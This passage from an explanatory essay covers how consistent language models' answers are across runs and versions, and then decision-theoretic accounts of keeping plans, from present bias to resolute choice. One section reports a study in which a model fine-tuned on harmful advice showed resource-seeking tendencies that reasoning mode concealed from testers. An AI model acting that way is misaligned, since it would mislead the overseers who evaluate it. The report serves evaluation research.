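When answering directly, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) scored 0.99 and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) scored 0.92. Kour and colleagues conclude that larger models are more reliable, although the small Llama did as well as GPT-4o. The large Llama's score fell to 0.96 and the small one's to 0.89 when they were prompted to reason first. The scores fell to 0.93 and 0.82 when the models were also prompted to review their reasoning and reconsider.

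Reasoning lowered the scores of nine of the ten models. The exception, DeepSeek 2.5, rose from 0.89 to 0.90. Averaged over all ten, the scores were 0.92 for direct answers, 0.90 with reasoning and 0.88 with reconsideration. These drops are more substantial than they look, because even a model that tossed a coin between "agree" and "neutral" on every question would be expected to score 0.875.

Kour and colleagues suggest that reasoning can take a different path each time and can raise conflicting considerations that make the answer less stable. They also report that newer versions are less consistent in a different sense, which is whether a model takes the same side on different questions about one topic. Llama 3.3 repeated its answers more reliably than any other model but had the lowest score for taking one side.

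Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. When Buchanan and Foster gave four small open-weight models investment choices, asking the models to reason generally made their choices more deterministic. It also increased the effect of an option's position in all four. For Llama 3.1 (8B), this effect rose from 0.17 to 2.63 on the scale of the score gap Δ. Between two equally good investments, that raises the share of runs in which the model chooses the favoured position from about 54% to about 93%. Qwen 3 (8B) also switched which position it favoured. Some of the added repeatability may therefore come from position bias.

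*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five frontier models with thinking mode on and off. Each model judged ten moral scenarios, each worded two ways. In both modes, every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each dropped from ten to nine with thinking on, but a difference of one scenario is too small to show an effect. The comparison also measures consistency across wordings, not across repeated runs of the same prompt.

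Retest figures from *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) suggest that reasoning models are more consistent. On a set of moral judgements, GPT-5.4 Thinking had a retest reliability of 95.6% through the API, and GPT-5.3 Instant had 89.8%. The models are also different versions, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Both were less reliable in the chat interface, at 90.6% and 86.4%. A company that tests a model through the API but offers it through a chat interface may therefore overestimate how often its answers will repeat.

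How reasoning affects consistency probably depends on the question. When the answer can be calculated, as in the gamble for points, different runs tend to reach the same one. Questions about surrogacy or free speech can't be settled by calculation, so different runs can rely on different arguments and reach different answers. This would reconcile Kour and colleagues' result with the near-zero spreads of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which used their default reasoning settings. But the studies differ in their models as well as their questions, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

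### The same questions over several weeks

Few researchers have retested the same model after a few weeks. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* retested eight models at temperature zero on choices between conflicting values, such as security and personal freedom. After three to four weeks, between 91.7% and 98.6% of the choices were the same. Choices were less consistent when the model had to make up a new story for each of five variants of the same conflict. All five choices agreed in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases.

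Comparing the two ranges directly overstates the effect of the story, since five answers are less likely to all agree than two. If every conflict behaved alike, the five-way figures would correspond to agreement of about 81% to 87% between any two stories. That is still lower than the retest agreement, which supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. With only two options, at least three of the five choices must always agree, so this agreement is not evidence of genuine preferences, although the paper presents it as such.

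*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) provides the most detailed record of change over time. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to rate the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days, each time in a fresh chat. The configurations were Gemini Flash, a Mistral chatbot, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. The ratings are policy judgements rather than choices between payoffs, but the design separates several sources of variation that other studies mix together.

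Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for the Claude and Gemini models, and by 0.55 for Mistral. The difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger between runs on consecutive days. Vasilyev attributes this increase mainly to the order of the list, which changed daily, since one more day of news could hardly change how a model judges an old policy. Except for Mistral, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points over the next 24 days, about as much as it had when the list was reordered.

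Most of the larger shifts came from changes to the service. Claude Sonnet 5's ratings changed on exactly the six days when its stated knowledge cutoff was August 2026 instead of January. Mistral's ratings shifted when its chat interface changed in the middle of the month, and they stayed different. Claude Opus 5 was markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Opus 5.5 was released. Users would have seen little or no sign of any of these changes.

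Requesting a dated model identifier should give developers more protection against unannounced changes, but perhaps not completely. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a dated version of GPT-4o evaluated an agent that adapts to feedback. In May 2026, a measure of how strongly the two influenced each other averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. Eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the test software or a change in the surrounding service, although the researchers did check the procedure and the identifier.

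Many comparisons between versions lack a baseline for ordinary variation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou as an exception. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and also reported that the same version disagreed with itself on a repeat 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

Kaplan's experiment shows that reasoning can hide a change in a model. He trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. He then asked the copies about matters such as whether they would seek more resources than their task required. With reasoning on, copies trained on advice that was up to three-quarters harmful answered no differently from a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share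 rose.

Kaplan altered the model on purpose, so a commercial update may not behave this way. But a tester who compares two versions only with reasoning on could miss a change that an operator would see after turning reasoning off to save money. Version comparisons should cover every reasoning setting available to users.

### Error-incoherence, the "hot mess" measure

One much-discussed paper appears to contradict the trend towards steadier models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

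error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose two models each get 20% of their answers wrong, on average, on a test of ten two-option questions. One always misses the same two questions and gets the other eight right. Its answers never differ between runs, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has an 80% chance of getting each question right. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, its average score is 0.8, its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.16/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.8.

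Hägele and colleagues mainly used a probability-based version of this split and found the same overall pattern with squared errors. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and a safety questionnaire, generally with at least 30 runs per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

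Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty alone might have produced this result. To check, the researchers split each question's runs at the median amount of reasoning for that question. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, though accuracy was similar in both halves. This is possible because most of these tasks allow many different wrong answers, and the wrong answers varied more in the longer runs.

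Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because a model with more room to reason corrects more of its own mistakes. Averaging several answers from o4-mini also helped, and the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. But averaging is of little use to an agent whose actions can't be undone.

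Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple optimisation procedure step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

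Error-incoherence can rise while a model's answers become more repeatable, because it measures the share of the error that comes from variation between runs. Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly half the time. Two runs then give the same answer 50% of the time, and error-incoherence is 0.5. If an improved version is right nine times in ten, agreement rises to 82%, but error-incoherence rises to 0.9, because the few remaining errors are exceptions to what the model usually does. Hägele and colleagues' findings therefore don't imply that larger models repeat themselves less, and they are compatible with the falling spreads in the gamble for points.

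The measure also requires a correct answer, and a choice between $100 and $110 a week later doesn't have one. Even if we count waiting for the $110 as correct, the measure uses only the final choice in each run, not whether it matched the model's plan. Suppose one model plans to wait in every run but then always takes the $100. Its error-incoherence is 0 because its final choice never varies. Another model plans to take the $100 in half of its runs and to wait for the $110 in the other half, and it always follows its plan, yet its error-incoherence is 0.5.

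## What it means for a plan to be dynamically consistent

A test of dynamic consistency compares how an agent ranks its later options in advance with how it ranks them when the time comes. Sarin and Wakker (1998) formalize this in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* by comparing two versions of one decision tree. In their example, a company decides whether to make a product, learns whether its production costs are high or low, and then makes a marketing decision. In one version, the company decides on the marketing after it learns the costs, while in the other it must commit to a complete plan at the start. Dynamic consistency requires the company to make the same choices in both versions.

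A complete plan specifies what to do after each piece of news in the tree. If the company planned a small launch for high costs and a large one for low costs, it follows the plan by launching small after learning that costs are high.

### Broken plans, justified revisions and failed execution

The model in the opening example broke its plan, because all it had learned by payday was that four weeks had passed, which it had expected. If the payer had gone bankrupt, the model could have taken the $100 without being inconsistent, since "wait for the $110" was shorthand for a fuller plan and didn't cover bankruptcy. A tester can check this by asking the model in week zero what it would do if the payer went bankrupt. If it says it would take the $100, then doing so after a bankruptcy follows the fuller plan. This check matters because something always happens between making a plan and reaching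 the node where the agent acts on it, and an agent could otherwise excuse any broken plan by pointing to some news.

Sometimes the model's ranking stays the same but the action doesn't match it. Suppose the model sends the command to wait, but the payment program times out and pays the $100 by default. The payment record looks the same as it would after a broken plan, but the model still ranked waiting first, so the error was in the execution. The log of commands would show this. An unlucky draw in sampling is harder to recognise because it can't be identified from a single run.

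A plan can also be carried out after the agent's ranking of the options has changed. Ulysses, tied to the mast, wants to steer for the sirens as soon as he hears them, but the ropes hold and the ship sails home as planned.

### Payments at different dates

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz asked whether people who are free to reconsider a plan will follow it if everything, including their own future desires, turns out as they expected. He showed that in general they will not. His planner weights each future date by how far away it is. As time passes, the dates get closer and their weights change, so the best plan can change even if the planner learns nothing new.

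The usual modern version of this idea is the β-δ model, which economists such as David Laibson, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin developed in the 1990s:

value now = payoff now + β × (δ × payoff in one week + δ² × payoff in two weeks + …)

The factor δ is the ordinary discount factor, which applies again for each further week of delay. The factor β applies once to everything that isn't immediate. If β is below 1, the agent has a present bias, meaning it gives extra weight to whatever it can have immediately.

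With β = 0.7 and δ = 1, suppose each dollar counts as one unit of value before discounting. In week zero both payments lie in the future, so the $100 is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 and the $110 is worth 0.7 × 110 = 77, and the agent plans to wait. In week four the $100 is immediate and worth 100, while the $110 is still a week away and worth 77, so the agent takes the $100. The agent switches because β reduces both values by the same proportion in week zero, which leaves their order unchanged, but reduces only the value of the $110 in week four.

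Exponential discounting, where every week of delay multiplies the value by the same factor k, never produces this reversal. In week zero the agent compares 100 × k⁴ with 110 × k⁵. Dividing both by k⁴ gives 100 and 110 × k, the same values it compares in week four. The table shows the value of the $100, then the $110, for the present-biased agent and for two exponential discounters.

| Week of judgement | β = 0.7, δ = 1 | k = 0.95 | k = 0.90 |
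|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 and 77: wait | 81.5 and 85.1: wait | 65.6 and 65.0: take $100 |
| 3 | 70 and 77: wait | 95.0 and 99.3: wait | 90.0 and 89.1: take $100 |
| 4 | 100 and 77: take $100 | 100 and 104.5: wait | 100 and 99.0: take $100 |

The agent in the last column is impatient but dynamically consistent, because it intends from the start to take the $100. One week before payday, the present-biased agent still prefers to wait, so a tester who stopped asking in week three would miss the reversal.

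Strotz proved that exponential discounting is the only pattern of this kind under which an agent keeps every plan. If λ(d) is the weight on a payoff d weeks away, the week-zero ranking depends on the ratio λ(5)/λ(4) and the payday ranking on λ(1)/λ(0). These ratios must be equal for the two rankings to agree whatever the amounts. The same goes for every other pair of neighbouring weeks, so each extra week must multiply the weight by the same factor k, which gives λ(d) = kᵈ. Strotz's example is someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. The person keeps the plan if the two years have the same relative importance in 1957 as they did in 1956.

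"Every plan" is a strong condition because even an agent with a present bias will keep many of its plans. With β = 0.7, the agent reverses only if the later payment is between $100 and about $143. It would wait for $150, which is worth 105 to it on payday. An agent with β = 0.95 would wait for the $110, worth 104.5. A tester who tries one pair of amounts and sees no reversal therefore learns little about how the agent discounts.

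Strotz also distinguishes between how far away a date is and which date it is. He might care more about champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as strong in March as in September. Suppose the model's user has rent to pay in week four. The rent makes the $100 more valuable when judged from week zero as well as from week four, so it gives the model a reason to plan on taking the $100 but no reason to change its mind later. Only the part of the weight that depends on how near the date is can make the model change its plan.

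Strotz thought that a person whose best plan keeps changing in this way is not obviously irrational, and that following an old plan merely because it was once the best would be a mistake. But he also thought a rational person should take future changes of mind into account, and economists have since distinguished several ways of doing so.

### A plan that a chance event overturns

People can also abandon a plan when no delay is involved. Many people would take $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000. If both probabilities are divided by four, the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and many of the same people switch to the chance of $4,000. Economists call this the common ratio effect, and Maurice Allais described an example with much larger sums in 1953.

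The pattern conflicts with expected utility theory, under which an agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, preferring the sure $3,000 means that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). Preferring the 20% chance means that 0.2 × u(4,000) is greater than 0.25 × u(3,000). Multiplying both sides of the second inequality by four makes 0.8 × u(4,000) greater than u(3,000), so no utilities satisfy both inequalities.

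The choice can be put in a tree that begins with a random draw. With probability 75%, the game ends and the agent gets nothing. With probability 25%, the agent reaches a decision node, where it can take $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the draw, planning to take the $3,000 gives a 25% chance of $3,000, while planning to gamble gives a 20% chance of $4,000 (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). An agent with the common ratio pattern prefers the second, so it plans to gamble. But if it reaches the node, the $3,000 is certain, and the agent takes it instead of gambling.

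The agent has learned that it got through the draw, but it made its plan for exactly that case, and the odds and prizes are what it expected. So it has broken its plan, even if the draw took only a second.

An agent can show this pattern if it weights probabilities unevenly. Suppose it treats an 80% chance as if it were 60%, a 25% chance as 29% and a 20% chance as 26%, but gives certainty its full weight. Before the draw, the plan to gamble is worth 0.26 × 4,000 = 1,040 and the plan to take the sure money is worth 0.29 × 3,000 = 870. At the node, the gamble is worth 0.60 × 4,000 = 2,400 and the sure money is worth 3,000. The agent applies the same weights both times, but its ranking reverses because going from certainty to 80% reduces the weight far more than going from 25% to 20%.

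### From keeping plans to the independence axiom

Expected utility theory rests on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that it gets the same thing in both cases when that chance doesn't come up. The common ratio pattern violates this axiom. Dynamic consistency and two other conditions together imply the axiom. We can see how in the tree by starting with an agent that prefers the sure $3,000 when offered the two options on their own.

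1. Consequentialism, as Sarin and Wakker use the word, requires an agent to judge a node only by what can still happen from there. The options at the node are the same ones the agent saw on their own, so it has to prefer the $3,000 at the node too.
2. Dynamic consistency requires the ranking in advance to match the ranking at the node. Before the draw, the agent therefore has to prefer the plan of taking the $3,000.
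3. Reduction of compound lotteries requires an agent to care only about the overall probability of each prize, however many stages lead to it. The two plans are then simply a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and the agent has to prefer the first.

The same steps work for any two options, any chance of reaching the node and any prize for not reaching it, so the conditions together imply the independence axiom. An agent with the common ratio pattern must therefore violate at least one of the three conditions.

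The agent in the previous example violated dynamic consistency, but an agent can keep its plans by giving up reduction instead. It could evaluate the tree by what decision analysts call folding back, starting at the end and replacing each node with the value of the best option there. With the same weights as before, the node is worth 3,000, since the gamble is worth only 2,400. The whole tree is then worth 0.29 × 3,000 = 870, and the agent plans to take the $3,000 and does. But its choice depends on whether the risk comes in one step or two, because it would choose the 20% chance of $4,000 if someone offered it the same two plans as one-stage lotteries.

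### Hammond and Machina on risks already borne

Peter Hammond gave the best-known defence of this route to expected utility. His *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) uses "consequentialism" for a broader requirement. If two trees make the same consequences achievable, the agent must end up with the same consequences in both, whatever their shapes. A tree where the agent commits before the draw and one where it chooses afterwards offer the same lotteries, so this requirement takes the place of both dynamic consistency and reduction. Hammond separately requires the agent to treat the rest of a tree as it would if that part were the whole problem, which is what Sarin and Wakker call consequentialism.

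Grilo (2026) posted a plain-language summary of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* by Claude Opus 5, and Hammond called the summary very good. According to the summary, if these requirements hold in every possible finite tree, they yield a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. Adding continuity, so that a tiny change in the odds can't abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable, yields expected utility.

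Mark Machina, another economist, rejects the step in which an agent ignores what might have happened. He argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) that an agent at a node should take account of the risks it has already borne. At the node in the common ratio tree, such an agent still counts the 75% chance of nothing that it has just survived, so it still compares a 25% chance of $3,000 with a 20% chance of $4,000 and gambles as planned. It would take the sure $3,000 if the same two options came without the draw, so it violates independence, but it keeps its plans.

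Fairness is an intuitive reason to let the past affect a choice. A parent with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat directly to either child. After the toss, the losing child could argue that the parent is now giving the treat directly to the other child, and so, by the parent's own preference, should toss again. Most parents would answer that the child has already had a fair chance, which appeals to a risk that no longer exists.

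Hammond replies that anything that ought to affect a decision belongs in the description of the consequences. "Getting the treat after a fair toss" and "getting the treat because the parent chose you" are then different outcomes, and the parent can prefer one to the other without violating independence. The same applies to regret. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $3,000 may be worse than winning nothing in a game where the odds were always poor, and if so, the common ratio pattern need not violate independence. But if every difference in history can count as a difference in outcome, no pattern of choices can violate independence. Hammond's argument therefore works only with some limit on which differences count, and people who disagree about past risks will also disagree about that limit.

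The argument from exploitation mainly supports keeping plans, though it is often used to support independence. Suppose an agent in the common ratio tree initially plans to take the $3,000. Before the draw, it prefers the gamble, so it pays $1 to switch. If it reaches the node, it pays another $1 to switch back. It loses $1 if it doesn't reach the node and $2 if it does, and either way it could have had the same result for free. Machina's agent would refuse the second trade, so the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to accept consequentialism.

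A more practical difficulty for Machina's agent is that it has to remember the risks it has faced. Two agents with identical options may have to choose differently because of draws long ago, and it isn't clear how far back they should look. If a language model's session reaches the node with notes that list the two options but leave out the draw, the model can't take the draw into account, and it will take the sure money.

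The dispute also affects how to test a model. To test dynamic consistency, the tester has to let the model reach the node with its history intact. Suppose the tester instead asks one session for its plan before the draw, then asks a fresh session to choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. Calling the model inconsistent if the answers differ assumes consequentialism. A model of Machina's kind would give those same two answers and would still gamble as planned if it went through the whole tree.

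Hammond's theorem is also about behaviour, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Anthony DiGiovanni made this point in the discussion under Grilo's post, and Grilo agreed. The framework assumes that the agent always finds at least one option acceptable. An agent that can't compare two options and picks arbitrarily looks just like one that finds them equally good.

### What people do

*Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) tested the conditions behind these arguments with real money. Of its four principles, only timing independence failed. Under this principle, people should choose the same option whether they commit before the chance event or choose after it. Their plans and later choices differed, as in the worked example, while reduction and the rule of ignoring past risks held.

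Investors show a larger reversal. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) studied 187,521 customers of an online brokerage that makes traders plan their exit whenever they open a position, by setting one limit at which it closes after a loss and another at which it closes after a gain. Of these traders, 46% most often planned to exit after a smaller loss than gain, which the researchers call a loss-exit plan. Another 32% most often planned the reverse, and 22% most often set equal limits, the brokerage's default.

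Traders can change the limits later or close a position by hand. They most often responded to a losing position by moving the loss limit further away, and to a winning one by selling before it reached the gain limit. The median position started with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit, after allowing for borrowed money, and ended with a loss limit 5.46 points larger than its gain limit.

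Some of these traders may have been revising their plans for good reasons, since a falling price can reflect news about a currency. The typical position lasted only 3.6 hours, which makes such news less likely but doesn't rule it out. Heimer and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which losses gave participants no new information. Participants could bet 50 cents on a fair gamble that doubled or lost the stake, up to 26 times in a row, and could stop at any time. They knew the odds, which never changed.

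The researchers randomly assigned 99 people to set binding gain and loss limits in advance and another 99 to decide round by round. Among the planners who chose to bet, 84% set a loss-exit plan and 7% set the reverse, and the average gain limit was more than three times the average loss limit. By contrast, the people who decided round by round were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

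In simulations, the planners' limits led to a loss 48.6% of the time and a gain 39.5% of the time, with small losses and occasional large gains. The people who decided round by round lost less often (35.8%) and gained more often (48.1%), but their results were skewed towards large losses.

The plans and the choices came from different people, so the comparison shows a reversal on average but can't identify who would have broken a plan. In another treatment, the researchers followed the same people throughout, with non-binding limits, and most departed from their limits in a similar way. Fewer people started betting when they couldn't commit, which might have distorted the comparison, but the difference remained when the researchers removed loss-exit planners from the data until the two groups were equally large.

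Heimer and colleagues find that prospect theory, a model of how people judge gains and losses, fits these results best. The model includes uneven probability weights like those in the worked example. In advance, people overweight the small chance of a large win that a loss-exit plan offers. Once they have lost some money, a further loss feels less painful than the first, and they keep betting for a chance to break even. Present bias would not explain these results, since it gives people no reason to treat gains and losses differently.

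In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) examined reversals that arise when people don't know the odds. Their 157 participants in Rotterdam bet on the colour of a card from a bag of 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even. Each half contained 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow. Both halves had the same number of blue cards, but participants didn't know that number.

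Participants first chose which colour to bet on if the card was odd and which if it was even, for a prize of €10. Betting on red both times wins with 66 of the 200 cards. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins with exactly 67, because any shortage of blue cards among the odd ones is matched by extra yellow cards among the even ones. A person who dislikes unknown odds should therefore choose this combination, since its odds are as certain as red's and slightly better.

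The participants then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose again. Suppose it was odd. Red now wins with 33 cards out of 100, while blue wins with an unknown number between 1 and 67. The yellow bet on even cards can no longer make up for a shortage of blue, so someone who dislikes unknown odds will want to switch to red. But the card's number gives no information about its colour, and the first choice already covered both cases.

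Separate questions had identified 51 participants as averse to unknown odds. Of these, 47% violated dynamic consistency, compared with 21% of the 66 who were neutral. The averse participants violated consequentialism less often, in 26% of cases. The reversal is clearest among participants who had started with one of the blue-and-yellow combinations. In that group, 17 of the averse participants (77%) switched to red and four kept their bet, while only two of the neutral participants (10%) switched to red.

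In total, 66% of participants were dynamically consistent, but this figure overstates their consistency. It includes 43 people who bet on red throughout, even though red was the slightly worse choice at the start. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that these people took a shortcut by choosing the known odds. If their choices aren't counted as consistent, the share falls to 39%. Each departure also cost only about five cents on average, so participants had little reason to think hard, though their choices didn't look random.

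An agent can be averse to unknown odds and still avoid such reversals. Sarin and Wakker show that an agent which judges each option by the worst odds it considers possible can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism in a given tree, if its uncertainty at each stage is separate from its uncertainty at the others. In the Rotterdam bag it wasn't separate, because both halves had the same mix of colours. So the combined bet removed the uncertainty only until the participants knew which half the card came from.

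When they placed their first bets, the participants did not know they would choose again. The experiment therefore can't show whether those who switched would have predicted the change, or what they would have done about it.

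## Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

The agent with β = 0.7 plans to wait for the $110 but prefers the $100 once it falls due. Economists and philosophers call such an agent naive, sophisticated or resolute, depending on how it handles this change. A naive planner expects in week zero to wait, and is wrong. A sophisticated planner predicts that it will take the $100, and plans with that in mind. A resolute planner waits as planned, even though by week four it would rather have the $100.

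### How each one plans

A naive planner assumes that its later choices will follow its present ranking. It compares all the plans open to it, picks the one it now ranks highest and takes the first step. At the next node it starts again with whatever ranking it has by then. If the ranking has changed, it breaks its plan without having expected to.

A sophisticated planner knows how its ranking will change. It predicts what it will choose at the last node, uses that to predict its choice at the node before, and continues back to the present. It then takes the option that leads to the best outcome given those predictions. At each later node, it chooses what it predicted.

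A resolute planner picks the plan it now likes best, just as a naive planner does, but it correctly expects to follow that plan. At later nodes it keeps to the plan unless it has learned something the plan didn't allow for.

In the $100 example, the naive planner holds out in week zero and takes the $100 in week four. The sophisticated planner predicts that holding out will also end with $100 in week four, so it has no reason to prefer holding out to settling. In week zero it values the $110 at 77 and the $100 at 70, so it would pay up to $7 immediately to lock in the $110. The resolute planner waits and gets the $110 without paying anything.

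O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), credit Strotz and Robert Pollak with setting out the naive and sophisticated assumptions, though neither Strotz nor Pollak did much to compare their consequences. Peter Hammond, in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976), discussed someone who wants to try an addictive drug and then stop, but the drug will change their tastes. A naive planner tries it and keeps taking it. A sophisticated planner predicts the change and never starts. Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute planner would try the drug and then stop, despite wanting more.

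### A task and a treat

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare planners using two stories about a cinema whose films get better over four Saturdays. Seeing them is worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. In the first story, a person has to write a report on one of those Saturdays and miss that day's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever they write it, so only the value of the film they miss differs. In the second, the person has one free ticket to use.

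With β = 1/2 and no other discounting, anything in the future counts half as much as it would now. The table shows how the person values each Saturday's film at different times. The lowest number in a row is best for the report, where the values are costs, and the highest is best for the ticket, where they are rewards.

| Judged in | Week 1 film | Week 2 film | Week 3 film | Week 4 film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
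| Week 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Week 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Week 2 | past | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Week 3 | past | past | 8 | 6.5 |
| Week 4 | past | past | past | 13 |

An agent without present bias compares 3, 5, 8 and 13 and writes the report in week 1.

In week 1, the naive planner compares 3 with 2.5, 4 and 6.5, and plans to write the report in week 2. In week 2 it compares 5 with 4 and 6.5, and puts the report off to week 3. In week 3 it compares 8 with 6.5 and puts the report off again. In week 4 it has to write the report and misses the best film, a loss of 13. The three delays break three plans if the planner also made one in week 0, when writing the report in week 1 looked best, and two if it started planning in week 1.

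The sophisticated planner works backwards. If it has not written the report before week 3, it will compare 8 with 6.5 and wait. Waiting in week 2 therefore means writing in week 4, so in week 2 it will compare 5 with 6.5 and write. Waiting in week 1 therefore means writing in week 2, so it compares 3 with 2.5, waits, and writes the report in week 2.

O'Donoghue and Rabin do not discuss resolute planners, but the table shows what one would do. If it made its plan in week 0, it writes the report in week 1. If it made its plan in week 1, it writes in week 2, although by then it would rather leave the report until week 3.

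With the ticket, an agent without present bias waits for the 13. The naive planner also intends to wait, because 6.5 is the highest number in the rows for weeks 1 and 2. In week 3 it compares 8 with 6.5 and uses the ticket.

The sophisticated planner predicts that choice in week 3. In week 2, waiting would get it the film worth 8, which it would value at only 4 that week, so it would take the film worth 5. In week 1, waiting would get it the film worth 5, which it values at only 2.5 that week, so it takes the film worth 3. The resolute planner decides in week 1 to wait for week 4 and does so, passing up the film worth 8 in week 3 even though it then values the last film at only 6.5.

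| Planner | Writes the report | Uses the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | week 1, cost 3 | week 4, worth 13 |
| Naive | week 4, cost 13 | week 3, worth 8 |
| Sophisticated | week 2, cost 5 | week 1, worth 3 |
| Resolute, plan made in week 1 | week 2, cost 5 | week 4, worth 13 |

None of these procedures involves chance, so each agent would do the same thing on every rerun. If a tester ran the naive planner a hundred times and asked it in week 1 of each run when it would write the report, it would always say "next week" and always write the report in week 4.

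### Kept plans and consistent preferences

In week 1 the sophisticated planner plans to write the report in week 2, and it keeps that plan, but its preferences are still dynamically inconsistent. In week 1 it thinks that if the report is still unwritten in week 3, writing it then would be better than leaving it to week 4 (4 against 6.5). In week 3 it would think the opposite (8 against 6.5). This reversal never shows in its behavior because the report is finished by then. The naive planner has the same preferences and differs only in what it expects itself to do later.

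A record of kept plans therefore doesn't prove that an agent's preferences are consistent. The agent may have predicted its reversals and planned around them, or it may be resolute. To find out, a tester has to ask the agent about the nodes it avoids, or place it at one.

Sometimes an agent's choices are enough to show that its preferences are inconsistent. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe an activity that a person must do in one of three periods. Doing it in period 1 brings no reward and a later cost of 1. Doing it in period 2 brings an immediate reward of 5 and a later cost of 8, and doing it in period 3 brings a reward of 1 at no cost. Period 3 is better than period 1, so no agent with consistent preferences would choose period 1. But a sophisticated planner with β = 1/2 does. It knows that if it waited until period 2 it would act then, because it would value acting at 5 − 4 = 1 and waiting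 at only 0.5. It therefore acts in period 1, which it values at −0.5, to avoid acting in period 2, which it values in advance at −1.5.

Another sign is that removing an option the agent wouldn't have chosen changes what it does choose. Suppose the cinema closes in week 3, when the sophisticated ticket-holder wouldn't have gone anyway. It now predicts that in week 2 it will compare 5 with 6.5 and wait, so in week 1 it compares 3 with 6.5 and waits too. As a result, it sees the film worth 13 instead of the one worth 3.

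A sophisticated planner may even act earlier than an agent with no bias. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a paper is worth 12 if the author writes it on Friday and 18 on Saturday or Sunday, and the sport missed by writing is worth 3, 8 and 13 on those days. An unbiased author compares the net values of 9, 10 and 5 and writes on Saturday. A sophisticated author with β = 1/2 knows that on Saturday it would put the paper off to Sunday. Viewed from Friday, writing on Sunday is worth 2.5 and writing immediately is worth 6 − 3 = 3, so it writes on Friday, and an observer would see the opposite of procrastination.

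### When foresight makes things worse

The sophisticated ticket-holder sees the film worth 3, and the naive one sees the film worth 8. The sophisticated planner does worse even by its own standards in week 1, when it values the film worth 8 at 4. Predicting its choice in week 3 makes waiting in week 2 seem pointless, which makes waiting in week 1 seem pointless too. With the report, the same kind of prediction helps, because the agent sees in week 2 that another delay would make it miss the best film.

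O'Donoghue and Rabin show how much this can matter even when the bias is small. Suppose an agent has one activity to complete, and no cost or reward exceeds X. If the costs are immediate, a sophisticated planner loses at most X(1 − β)/β compared with an unbiased one, which is about 5% of X when β is 0.95. A naive planner can lose almost 2X, however close β is to 1, because it can repeat a small mistake many times. If the rewards are immediate, the naive planner's loss stays small, but the sophisticated planner can lose almost 2X, because each lapse it predicts gives it a reason to lapse earlier.

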